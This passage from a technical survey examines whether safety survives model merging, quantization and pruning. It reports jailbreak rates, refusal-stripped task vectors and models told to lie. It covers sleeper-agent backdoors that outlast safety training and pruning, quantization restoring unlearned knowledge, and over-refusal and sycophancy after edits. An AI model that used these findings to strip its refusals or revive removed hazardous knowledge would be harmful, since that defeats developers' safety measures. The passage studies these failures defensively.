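| with mathematics | 6% | 12% |
| with refusal removed | 30% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B, unmerged | 50% | 50% |
| with mathematics | 64% | 54% |
| with refusal removed | 58% | 68% |

The Qwen and Llama models with added mathematics look about equally safe on fixed prompts. Under the search, however, Qwen gave harmful answers to 28% of requests and Llama to 12%. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's rate runs from 17% to 42%. But with five times as many search steps, Qwen's rate rose to 40% while Llama's stayed at 12%, so Llama's resistance wasn't just the result of a short search.

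A second test put each request into several published jailbreak templates and scored the least refusing reply. It isn't fully adaptive, because the templates stay the same for every model, but it did more damage than the search in most cases. The researchers also used it on three further chat models with added mathematics:

| Chat model | Merged, fixed prompts | Merged, templates | Unmerged, templates |
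|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 22–24% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 70% | 76% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 70% | 54% |

The merged Gemma model was the safest of the five on fixed prompts, so a developer choosing by those scores would have picked it, but it was among the least safe with templates.

The results mostly don't support the study's initial idea that merging might weaken the deeper part of safety training while leaving the first words of a refusal intact. The original Gemma and the smaller Qwen were already easy to jailbreak, and the merged models inherited this weakness. The larger Qwen may be an exception, since its jailbreak rate rose from 54% to 70%, but that is a difference of eight requests out of 50. The only way to tell an inherited weakness from a new one is to test the unmerged chat model in the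 same way.

In Qwen, the refusal-stripped task vector raised harmful compliance from 24% to 52% on fixed prompts but only from 48% to 54% under the attacker's search, so it mainly gave ordinary users what a determined attacker could often get already. In Llama and Mistral, harmful compliance rose more under the search (by 12 and 18 points, respectively) than on fixed prompts (by 10 and 8).

The models' ranking depended on the attack used. The search got harmful answers from the merged Gemma for 4% of requests, and the templates did for 60%. For the merged Phi-4-mini, the figures were 32% and 14%, respectively. Phi-4-mini is therefore robust to those templates, but not necessarily to other attacks.

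### When refusal survives and judgement doesn't

Refusing is only one part of safety training. A model that moderates content or answers medical questions may also need to judge how harmful a request is. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested whether both abilities survive a merge. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to sort medical requests into four levels of harm and another to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two with equal weights:

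| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to classify | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged, linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged, SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged, TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged, DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merged models kept most of the refusals and lost nearly all of the classification ability. They also kept much of the over-refusal, refusing 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original model.

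Guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time. Scores far below that suggest the merged models often failed to give a harm level, perhaps because they refused instead. The original model's 0.3% probably has a similar cause, since nobody had trained it to answer in the required form. The merged models may therefore still represent how harmful a request is, even though they no longer report it. A classifier trained on their residual streams could test this.

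Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the changes. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular rather than opposed, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. Where their signs differed, TIES used the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time. The changes in the two-weight example above are also perpendicular, and one is four times as long as the other.

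The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000, which could explain why the refusal changes were so much larger. The researchers therefore retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Classification was still worse than guessing with every method, which suggests that the size of the changes was not the whole problem. Accuracy was 10.5% with linear averaging and SLERP, 0.4% with TIES, and 20.0% with DARE-TIES. With DARE-TIES, refusal of jailbreaks also fell to 29.2%.

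This rerun only partly supports the explanation. Shrinking the refusal changes shifted the balance under DARE-TIES, but the retrained model was already worse at refusing before the merge (77.0%, down from 88.0%). The researchers suggest scaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging, which would change their size without changing the training. Another useful control would be to merge the classifier with the untouched original model at equal weights. If classification also collapsed there, halving the classifier's task vector would be enough to cause the collapse, without competition from refusal.

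The experiment covers one model with a billion parameters, one pair of skills and one set of merge weights. It shows that a merged model can score well on refusals even though it has lost another safety skill, but not how often this happens in larger models.

### Merging with safety in mind

Some remedies move a model part of the way towards a safer one. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which amounts to shrinking the task vector. The paper reports less loss of safety and better performance on the new task, without extra safety data. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) adds the task vector of a safety-trained model to a specialist model. The specialist became about as safe as the safety-trained model and lost little of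 its expertise. The direction of the move matters. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging a chat model back towards its pretrained base lowered its scores on a test of toxic text.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, change only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. For each layer, they subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's to get a matrix $V$, which stands for what safety training changed. They then compare the fine-tuning change $\Delta W$ with its projection onto $V$:

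$$\rho = \cos\!\left(\Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W\right), \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

A low $\rho$ means fine-tuning moved the layer away from the directions that safety training used. If $\rho$ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, SafeMERGE averages that layer's change with the same layer's change in a second model, which the developer has fine-tuned on safety examples. $V$ also contains everything else that chat training changed, such as how to follow instructions, so a low $\rho$ is only a rough sign that the layer has become less safe.

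Four chat models fine-tuned on school mathematics or medical questions complied with between 12.5% and 28.3% of one set of harmful requests. SafeMERGE lowered this to between 7.5% and 11.1%, while accuracy on the new task either rose or fell by less than half a point. The simpler method of mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data resulted in compliance of between 7.5% and 13.7%.

In six of the eight cases, the model repaired with SafeMERGE gave fewer harmful answers than the chat model had before fine-tuning, so SafeMERGE must be adding safety training from the second model as well as restoring what was lost. That makes over-refusal a concern, but the main comparison includes no harmless requests that sound risky. It also uses only fixed prompts.

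Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, try to stop several task vectors from interfering with each other. They work in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each weight matters for each skill, by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss on examples of that skill.
2. Keep a change only if the weight ranks highly in both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.
3. Drop the changes to any weight that more than one skill has claimed.

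They merged a Llama-3-8B chat model with a mathematics model and a programming model:

| Model | Harmful compliance | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 21.5% | 81.1% | 1.0% |
| Mathematics model alone | 42.0% | 79.0% | not tested |
| Programming model alone | 61.3% | not tested | 33.6% |
| Merged, task arithmetic | 32.0% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| Merged, TIES | 41.3% | 53.0% | 50.2% |
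| Merged, Model Stock | 23.3% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| Merged, LED-Merging | 20.8% | 52.4% | 44.6% |

The choice of method made a large difference when three models were merged, unlike in the 120 merges with a single task vector. LED-Merging produced a model that complied with harmful requests about as often as the chat model did. Model Stock, an older averaging method, did nearly as well, but every merged model was much worse at school mathematics than the chat model alone.

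A similar problem affects the paper's most striking result. When LED-Merging combined a Mistral chat model with a mathematics model, the merged model's rate of harmful compliance was 16.0%, far below the 54.8% and 46.0% of the two original models. But it solved 50.3% of the school mathematics problems, almost exactly the chat model's score, while the mathematics model solved 75.4%, so the merge seems to have transferred very little mathematical skill. Avoiding conflicts between skills doesn't obviously explain why the merged model should be so much safer than either original. Broken replies could also lower the compliance rate, and a count of coherent refusals would help to rule this out.

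Ma, Shi and colleagues tested a more direct repair. They compared each chat model with a refusal-stripped copy and called the directions in which their weights differed the safety subspace. Before merging, they removed the part of the task vector that lay in this subspace. For example, if the subspace were the first axis and the task vector were (3, 1), they would add only (0, 1).

With the refusal-stripped task vector at $\lambda = 0.6$, the repair lowered harmful compliance on fixed prompts from 46.0% to 18.2% in Qwen and from 30.7% to 18.0% in Llama, close to the unmerged models' rates. Mathematics scores hardly changed. In Mistral, the repair returned compliance on fixed prompts to the unmerged model's rate, but the automated search still succeeded on 66% of requests, compared with 50% for the unmerged model.

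The repair succeeded partly because the researchers found the subspace with a model made by the same recipe as the one they merged. About 99% of that model's task vector, measured by squared length, lay inside the subspace. For a Qwen model whose refusals had been removed by fine-tuning instead, the share was 0.1%, no more than for an ordinary skill. Merging that model raised harmful compliance to 47%, and the repair lowered it only to 45%. Sending a few harmful requests to each model before merging would be a more sensitive check, though it wouldn't repair the merged model.

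Merging can also break a model's ability to write coherent text. In *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) merged two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models using five standard methods, and the merged models often repeated themselves endlessly. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from above 95% in both original models to between 24% and 27% after merging. Such a model could look safe on a test that counts only harmful answers.

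Their own method, sparse complementary fusion, starts from one model and copies in a small share of the other's weights instead of averaging the two. It chooses the weights that differ most, using a measure that combines the size of the change with its effect on the pattern of nearby weights. The merged reasoning model scored 95.2% on the same mathematics problems and rarely repeated itself. When the researchers merged a reasoning model with a safety-trained one, the merged model outperformed both on all seven safety benchmarks.

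That safety result comes from one pair of models. The paper also includes a proof of "semantic stability", but the proof treats the weights as if they were scores for possible words, so it doesn't limit how far the merged model's replies can differ from the original's. Testing is still needed to find out whether refusals survive.

Testing each model before merging isn't enough either. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can build models that are safe individually but become unsafe when merged.

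## Does honesty survive compression and merging?

Judging honesty takes more than reading the reply, because it depends on how the reply relates to what the model represents internally. Researchers use the word loosely for several properties, and a transformation can damage one and spare another:

- Truthfulness means that what the model states is true.
- Honesty in the strict sense means that the model states what it internally represents as true.
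- Calibration means that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.
- Sycophancy, a failing, means giving way to the user's view without good reason.

If a pruned model has lost the date of a treaty and gives a wrong one, its answer is untruthful but not dishonest. The answer would be dishonest if the model still represented the right date but gave the wrong one anyway, perhaps because the prompt rewarded the wrong answer. A model that gives wrong dates with 99% confidence is badly calibrated, and one that abandons the right date as soon as the user objects is sycophantic.

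Exact growth preserves all four properties until training resumes. The open questions concern approximate transformations.

### Quantized models told to lie

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They compared the 16-bit originals with 4-bit copies made by AWQ and GPTQ and 2-bit copies made by two newer methods, AQLM and AQLM-PV. In the main test, a model labels simple statements as true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India". Harder versions add "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or". The table shows accuracy for three of the models:

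| Model and method | Bits | Plain | "Not" | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 16 | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 55.9% |
| AWQ | 4 | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| GPTQ | 4 | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 59.4% |
| AQLM-PV, first version | 2 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 48.8% |
| AQLM-PV, second version | 2 | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 16 | 96.3% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 58.2% |
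| AWQ | 4 | 94.1% | 90.4% | 73.7% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 16 | 98.0% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 90.2% |
| AQLM-PV, first version | 2 | 97.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 84.0% |

Compressing models to 4 bits usually made little difference. The main exception was Qwen2.5-14B with AWQ, which lost 18 points on "and" statements, while the GPTQ copy lost nothing. At 2 bits, one version of the small Llama fell to the level of guessing on statements with "not", but the large Llama lost only a few points on most statements.

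The researchers then put 18 instructions before the statements. Six told the models to be honest, six gave them a neutral role and six told them to lie. Accuracy stayed high and stable with the honest and neutral instructions. The instructions to lie often made the models give false answers, and the effect varied a lot with the wording. But this happened at 16 bits as well as at 4 and 2, and the models were following instructions when they lied, so despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that quantization makes models more deceptive.

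Fu and colleagues tested whether the models still represented the truth while stating falsehoods. They used probes, small classifiers that read the residual stream. They recorded the stream just before each answer, trained a probe at each layer on five topics and tested it on a sixth. In Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ copy, the probes were close to 100% accurate in the upper layers, whether the models were told to be honest or to lie. The researchers conclude that the models "know" the truth internally.

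The lying models can probably still tell true from false, but the probes are weaker evidence of this than they seem. A model that always lies will answer "False" to every true statement and "True" to every false one, so a probe trained under an instruction to lie could score perfectly by detecting the planned answer rather than whether the statement is true. A better test would train the probe under an instruction to be honest and apply it, unchanged, under an instruction to lie. The models' accuracy is also evidence. A model that had lost the facts would be right about half the time whatever its instructions, so accuracy far below half means that it can still tell true from false.

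Quantized models did slightly worse on TruthfulQA. Llama-3.1-8B chose the best answer from a list for 38.6% of questions at 16 bits, about 36% at 4 bits and 31% to 32% at 2 bits. When it wrote its own answers, 60.1% were truthful at 16 bits and 59% to 60% at 4 bits. However, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a compressed model can keep its truthfulness score by answering fewer questions. The share of answers that contained useful information fell from 27.5% at 16 bits to about 23% at 4 bits.

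### Truth probes in pruned models

Pruning seems to do more damage to what probes can read. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda and then trained new probes on the pruned model. The table shows average accuracy at telling true statements from false ones, across 12 sets of statements. TPLO is the researchers' own variant of the pruning method:

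| Type of probe | Original | Wanda | TPLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained without labels | 82.2% | 55.2% | 60.2% |
| Difference of averages | 90.2% | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| TTPD, which treats negation separately | 93.2% | 85.6% | 87.9% |

Lost facts can't explain all of this. With logistic regression, accuracy on statements about the locations of cities fell from 98.9% to 89.7%. On the same statements with "not" added, it fell from 99.4% to 72.2%, although both sets depend on the same facts. The difference-of-averages probe did worse on the plain statements (76%) than on the negated ones (95%). The pruned model must therefore still have represented most of these facts, but in a form that led each probe to misclassify some statements. A developer who uses a truth probe to catch false statements should refit it after pruning,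 and even then it may work less well.

The researchers first tried keeping more weights in around layers 10 to 15, where true and false statements are easiest to separate, and pruning other layers harder. All four probes performed slightly worse than with uniform pruning, perhaps because much of the computation that makes the statements separable happens in earlier layers. TPLO corrects this by using a different rule in the first ten layers, one that prunes less from layers with many exceptionally important weights. Applying that rule to the whole network had already raised the accuracy of TTPD, the best probe, to 87.8%, so TPLO added very little for that probe.

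### Lost knowledge or lost access?

A compressed model that answers wrongly may have lost the fact, or it may only have lost the ability to produce it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) separates these cases by asking pruned models the same question with and without a list of possible answers. The models often failed to produce an answer they could still pick from the list. Smaller Qwen models more often failed at both tasks.

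Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a pruned model still knows, because some correct answers are guesses. Suppose a museum prunes its guide model, which then gets 40 questions wrong that it used to get right. Given four options for each, it picks the correct one 25 times. If it recognises $k$ answers and guesses the rest, then $k + (40-k)/4 = 25$, so $k = 20$. The model has therefore lost the knowledge behind about half of the new errors, and still has the rest but can't access it without the options. None of these errors is dishonest, since the model had no reason to mislead anyone.

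*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that pruned models often gave nonsensical replies unrelated to the question, though they did reasonably well on school mathematics, the usual material for retraining them. A truthfulness test that marks nonsense as false would overstate how much these models mislead.

Truthfulness tends to fall along with general ability because both depend on stored facts, which take up capacity. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study an idealised memory for facts that follow no pattern. They prove that when capacity is limited, the most efficient memory gives high confidence to some false claims instead of leaving gaps and abstaining.

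Suppose a simple memory has one slot for each fact, stores a short code there and accepts any claim whose code matches. A false claim matches by chance once in 256 times with 8-bit codes, and once in 16 with 4-bit codes. The smaller memory still accepts every true fact but also accepts 16 times as many falsehoods. The theorem suggests why a model with less capacity may invent facts instead of admitting ignorance, but it doesn't predict how many errors pruning and quantization cause, because they don't produce the most efficient memory.

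Refusal needs much less storage than facts do, because one learned response covers many requests. Compression can therefore weaken refusal while leaving most facts intact, or do the reverse. This is why truthfulness followed general performance in von Rad and colleagues' tests, while refusal can change independently of it.

Truthfulness depends on more than a model's capacity. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) measured how often models invent things when asked for code that cannot exist or that relies on nonexistent software. The rate was 77% for models with up to 7 billion parameters and 40% for those with at least 80 billion, but two gpt-oss models that differ mainly in size both had a rate of 46%. The TruthfulQA gains from Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's safety training suggest that training also matters.

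No study reports how much measured dishonesty is really lost knowledge. Lost knowledge, lost access to knowledge and broken output together probably account for most of it, because the usual tests consist of factual questions that give the model no reason to lie.

### Merging helpful, honest and harmless models

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to combine helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness by merging models. They trained five copies each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on pairs of better and worse answers, with three copies learning one goal each and two learning a combination. They then merged each model's five copies using 13 methods, including their own, RESM. In a second experiment, they trained a model in three successive stages and merged the results.

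Their honesty score is the share of replies to 500 difficult prompts in which GPT-4 found no invented or false information. It therefore measures truthfulness:

| Model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| Trained for honesty | 54.7% | 65.2% |
| Trained for helpfulness and harmlessness | 54.5% | 50.6% |
| 13 merges of separately trained copies | 53.0–59.3% | 56.1–61.8% |
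| 13 merges after successive training | 50.6–54.5% | 52.4–61.0% |

In the first experiment, 12 of the 13 Llama merges scored higher than the original, and some scored higher than every copy that went into them. All 13 Mistral merges scored lower than the original, so merging cancelled the benefit of honesty training. In the second experiment, only three of the Llama merges scored higher than the original, and all the Mistral merges again scored lower.

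With 500 prompts, chance alone can move a score by about four points, so many of the individual differences mean little. The losses in Mistral are more convincing because they are consistent, although the merges share components and so aren't independent tests. The paper recommends merging based on the average gain across the three goals, which was 15.0% for RESM on Llama. That average is a poor guide to honesty, which rose by 8.8% while harmlessness rose by 34.7%.

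### Better calibration at the expense of safety

Instruction tuning makes models overconfident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* measures this with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 60 are right, the error is 0.30.

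The researchers merged instruction-tuned models with their pretrained bases. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy and calibration error are for MMLU-Pro, and a higher score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, is safer:

| Weight on the tuned model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3% |
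| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2% |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4% |

The halfway merge was more accurate than either parent and had half the tuned model's calibration error, but it lost the whole safety gain on ToxiGen. Even lowering the merge weight from 1 to 0.9 removed about two thirds of that gain, while recovering about a fifth of the lost calibration.

The paper argues that this adds no new risk because the base model is already public and forms a "safety floor" that no merge can fall below, but its own results contradict this. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.3% on ToxiGen, and all nine merges scored lower, between 57.8% and 59.3%. Most of the merges also scored slightly higher than both parents on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. These differences are small, but averaging does not mathematically guarantee a floor, and if it can make a merge more accurate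 than both parents, it can also make one more harmful than both.

The argument also leaves out usefulness. The base Gemma follows only 19.4% of instructions, while the merge at 0.9 follows 76.2% and has lost much of its safety score, so the merge could be a better tool for misuse than the base. It is true that someone who can download the base and tuned models could make the merge themselves. But a company that replaces its tuned model with a merge should compare the merge with the model its customers use now.

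Temperature scaling is a safer choice for a developer who only wants better confidence estimates. It divides the logits by a constant when calculating confidence, so the ranking of possible answers stays the same. It needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy, but it doesn't change the weights. If the developer uses the scaled values only to report confidence, the model's replies and refusals don't change either.

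### Less sycophantic or just more stubborn?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, removed weights that support sycophancy. They estimated how much each weight contributed to 512 replies in which a model had given in to a mistaken user, and protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary replies. They then set 1,000 of the remaining weights, out of billions, to zero.

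After researchers removed selected weights from Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure from the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. The share also fell on questions and forms of pressure that the researchers had not used to choose the weights. The model's general abilities hardly changed. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect.

The edit also made the models less responsive to good corrections. The researchers measured how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported. In Llama, the effect of a mistaken user's claim fell by 35%, but the effect of a correct claim from a reliable source fell by 53%. Qwen2.5-7B did better, with falls of 42% and 25%. When the researchers chose weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same as in the original edit, which suggests that the two behaviours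 depend partly on the same weights.

A lower sycophancy score after compression could therefore be a bad sign, because the model may also have become less willing to accept reliable information. Even among unaltered models, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, but Opus 5 also accepted a reliable source far less often (27% against 98%). A tester needs both figures to tell whether a model is judging suggestions well or resisting them in general.

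These results come from deliberately editing a tiny number of weights, so they don't show how ordinary pruning affects sycophancy. Von Rad and colleagues' truthfulness score can't show this either, because it combines sycophancy with other errors.

### Lying for a reason

None of these studies tested whether an altered model lies when it has something to gain. Fu and colleagues list other forms of deception that their quantization tests leave out, including lies of omission and deception planned over several turns of a conversation. The two probe studies cover only quantization and the removal of single weights, not models with deleted or repeated layers, models running fewer experts, or merged models.

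A researcher could test for such lies without confusing them with lost knowledge by putting the relevant fact in the prompt. For example, the model could play a car dealer whose notes mention a faulty brake and who earns a bonus for each sale. The researcher would first ask a neutral question about the notes, then have a customer ask whether the brakes are sound. The useful measure is

$$\text{lying rate} = \frac{\text{cases answered correctly when neutral but falsely to the customer}}{\text{cases answered correctly when neutral}}$$

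A model that can no longer read the notes is excluded from both counts. If the rate rises after pruning or merging, forgotten facts can't be the reason. The researcher would still have to check that the false answers were coherent and that the model had understood the customer's question.

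## Do hidden triggers, unlearned knowledge and character traits survive?

Ordinary tests miss some of a model's dispositions, including hidden triggers. A model that seems to have forgotten something may still hold it in its weights. Fine-tuning on one subject can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Exact growth, which enlarges a network without changing its outputs, copies all of these. Compression and merging can weaken them, leave them intact or bring back what the developer tried to remove.

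### Triggers that outlast safety training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears and then act maliciously. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the malicious behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to find.

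Newer results are mixed. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, used four methods to plant triggers that make a chat model answer harmful requests. They then tried several defences, including a targeted repair of their own. The table shows the average share of triggered harmful requests that each model answered:

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | 4-bit quantization | Ordinary pruning | Targeted repair |
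|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 70.7% | 20.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 55.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 12.7% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 55.7% | 32.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning almost removed the triggers from three models, but both Llama models still answered more than half of the triggered requests. Quantization left most triggers working. Ordinary pruning weakened the triggers but did not remove them from any model.

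### Why pruning isn't a reliable cure

Pruning could plausibly destroy a hidden trigger before it damages general ability. A trigger comes from a short round of fine-tuning on one narrow task, so it might depend on only a few parts of the network, whereas general ability comes from long and varied training and probably depends on many.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted triggers survive pruning in a collection of models called *ToxScreen*. They compared five pruning strategies: removing attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights in the whole network, the smallest weights in each layer, or a random set of weights. They tried each at sparsities of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%, and measured general ability with MMLU.

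The results depended on what the trigger did. One kind of trigger suppressed refusal. Before pruning, it produced harmful answers to an average of about 21% of requests across the models. Removing half the attention heads lowered this to about 10%, and removing half the MLP layers lowered it to about 7%. MMLU accuracy fell from about 58% to between 43% and 45%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the trigger's effect weakened faster than general ability.

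The gap is smaller than it looks, because random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. The unpruned models scored 33 points above guessing and the pruned models about 19, so the pruned models kept roughly 58% of their measurable knowledge. The trigger kept 48% of its success rate in one case and 33% in the other. Removing half of the individual weights across the network cut the trigger's success rate to about 2%, but it also cut MMLU accuracy to about 30%, close to guessing.

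Another kind of trigger made the models' replies strongly negative in tone. It worked 46% of the time before pruning and about 26% of the time after structured pruning at 50%, and it weakened no faster than general ability. At 90% sparsity, it appeared to work 61% to 81% of the time, while MMLU accuracy was no better than guessing. Heavy pruning therefore can't be relied on to remove the unwanted behaviour, but the rise doesn't show that the trigger grew stronger, because a model this badly damaged might produce negative-sounding text with or without it.

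Refusal-suppressing triggers don't always fade under pruning either. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) tested five ways of planting each of two kinds of trigger in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives average success rates when the trigger was present:

| Effect of the trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | 4-bit quantization | Half the weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces a refusal | 84.1% | 38.0% | 81.5% | 27.2% |
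| Suppresses refusal | 96.1% | 83.8% | 83.0% | 85.7% |

According to the paper, this model already answered a fair number of harmful requests without a trigger, so part of the 85.7% may not depend on the trigger. The scoring method probably affects the success rate too. When Li and colleagues pruned the same chat model, the triggers' success rate fell to 20.9%. They counted a reply only if one classifier labelled it unsafe and another labelled it as following the harmful instruction, which would exclude many broken replies.

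Pruning is a poor way to remove a trigger the developer doesn't know about. How well it works depends on the hidden behaviour, which the developer can't observe. The trigger often still works at sparsities that leave the model useful. Pruning can also weaken ordinary refusals, so it may do more harm than good.

Li and colleagues' targeted repair works much better. It searches for character strings that make the model answer harmful requests, finds the neurons that respond most strongly to those strings, and shrinks those neurons' weights to 1% of their original size. This affects about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

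The strings it found looked like gibberish and had little in common with the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues' gradient-based searches also never recovered a planted trigger, finding general jailbreak strings instead. Li and colleagues' repair still disabled the original triggers, so a defender may not need the exact trigger but does need to know what kind of misbehaviour to search for.

Another option is to try candidate triggers one by one. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, which ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. This was an easy version of the task because the list included the trigger. A real trigger could be a long phrase, a writing style or the mention of a particular person.

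### Compression can restore unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making weapons, without retraining the model from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that storing an unlearned model's weights in 4 bits, a form of quantization, can restore much of the removed knowledge. Models unlearned with methods that also try to protect their other knowledge retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

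In one experiment, the researchers tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. Some methods used gradient ascent, which makes the text less likely, and others used preference training, which treats the text as a rejected answer. To protect other knowledge, they either trained on related text that the model should keep or held its predictions on that text close to the original's. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

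| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions held close | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference training, training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Preference training, predictions held close | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits, so quantization doesn't create this knowledge, which must have remained in the unlearned models. In tests on news articles, AWQ and GPTQ, which use calibration data, gave similar results to simple rounding.

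For three of the four methods in the table, 4-bit quantization also raised the model's score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep, so ordinary tests could make the quantized model look better. The score rose from 33.7 to 51.3 for gradient ascent with a constraint keeping predictions close to the original model's.

The likely explanation is that unlearning changes the weights very little. Developers use small training steps to avoid damaging other knowledge, and quantization then rounds many of the changes away. In the simplest kind of quantization, the distance between neighbouring values is

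$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\max |w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group and $N$ is the number of bits. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the largest weight is 200. The step is then 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits.

Suppose unlearning moves one of these weights from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, 30 becomes about 29.7 and 33 becomes about 32.8, so most of the change survives. If 4-bit rounding erases the change in nearly all the weights, the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original, which still has the knowledge.

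A change smaller than the step size can sometimes survive rounding, although Zhang and colleagues write that it must be larger. With a step size of 25, a weight that moves from 37 to 38 crosses the midpoint between 25 and 50, so its rounded value jumps from 25 to 50. If the weights are spread evenly and each moves by a hundredth of a step, about one in a hundred rounded values will jump and the rest won't change. Rounding therefore replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large, scattered ones, which may no longer suppress the knowledge.

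Pruning can cancel unlearning in a similar way. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.001 to 0.003, and magnitude pruning then removes every weight smaller than 0.01. The weight becomes zero in both the original and the unlearned model, so the change disappears. A change from 0.500 to 0.502 would survive. How much unlearned knowledge pruning restores therefore depends on whether unlearning mostly changed small weights.

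### Making unlearning last

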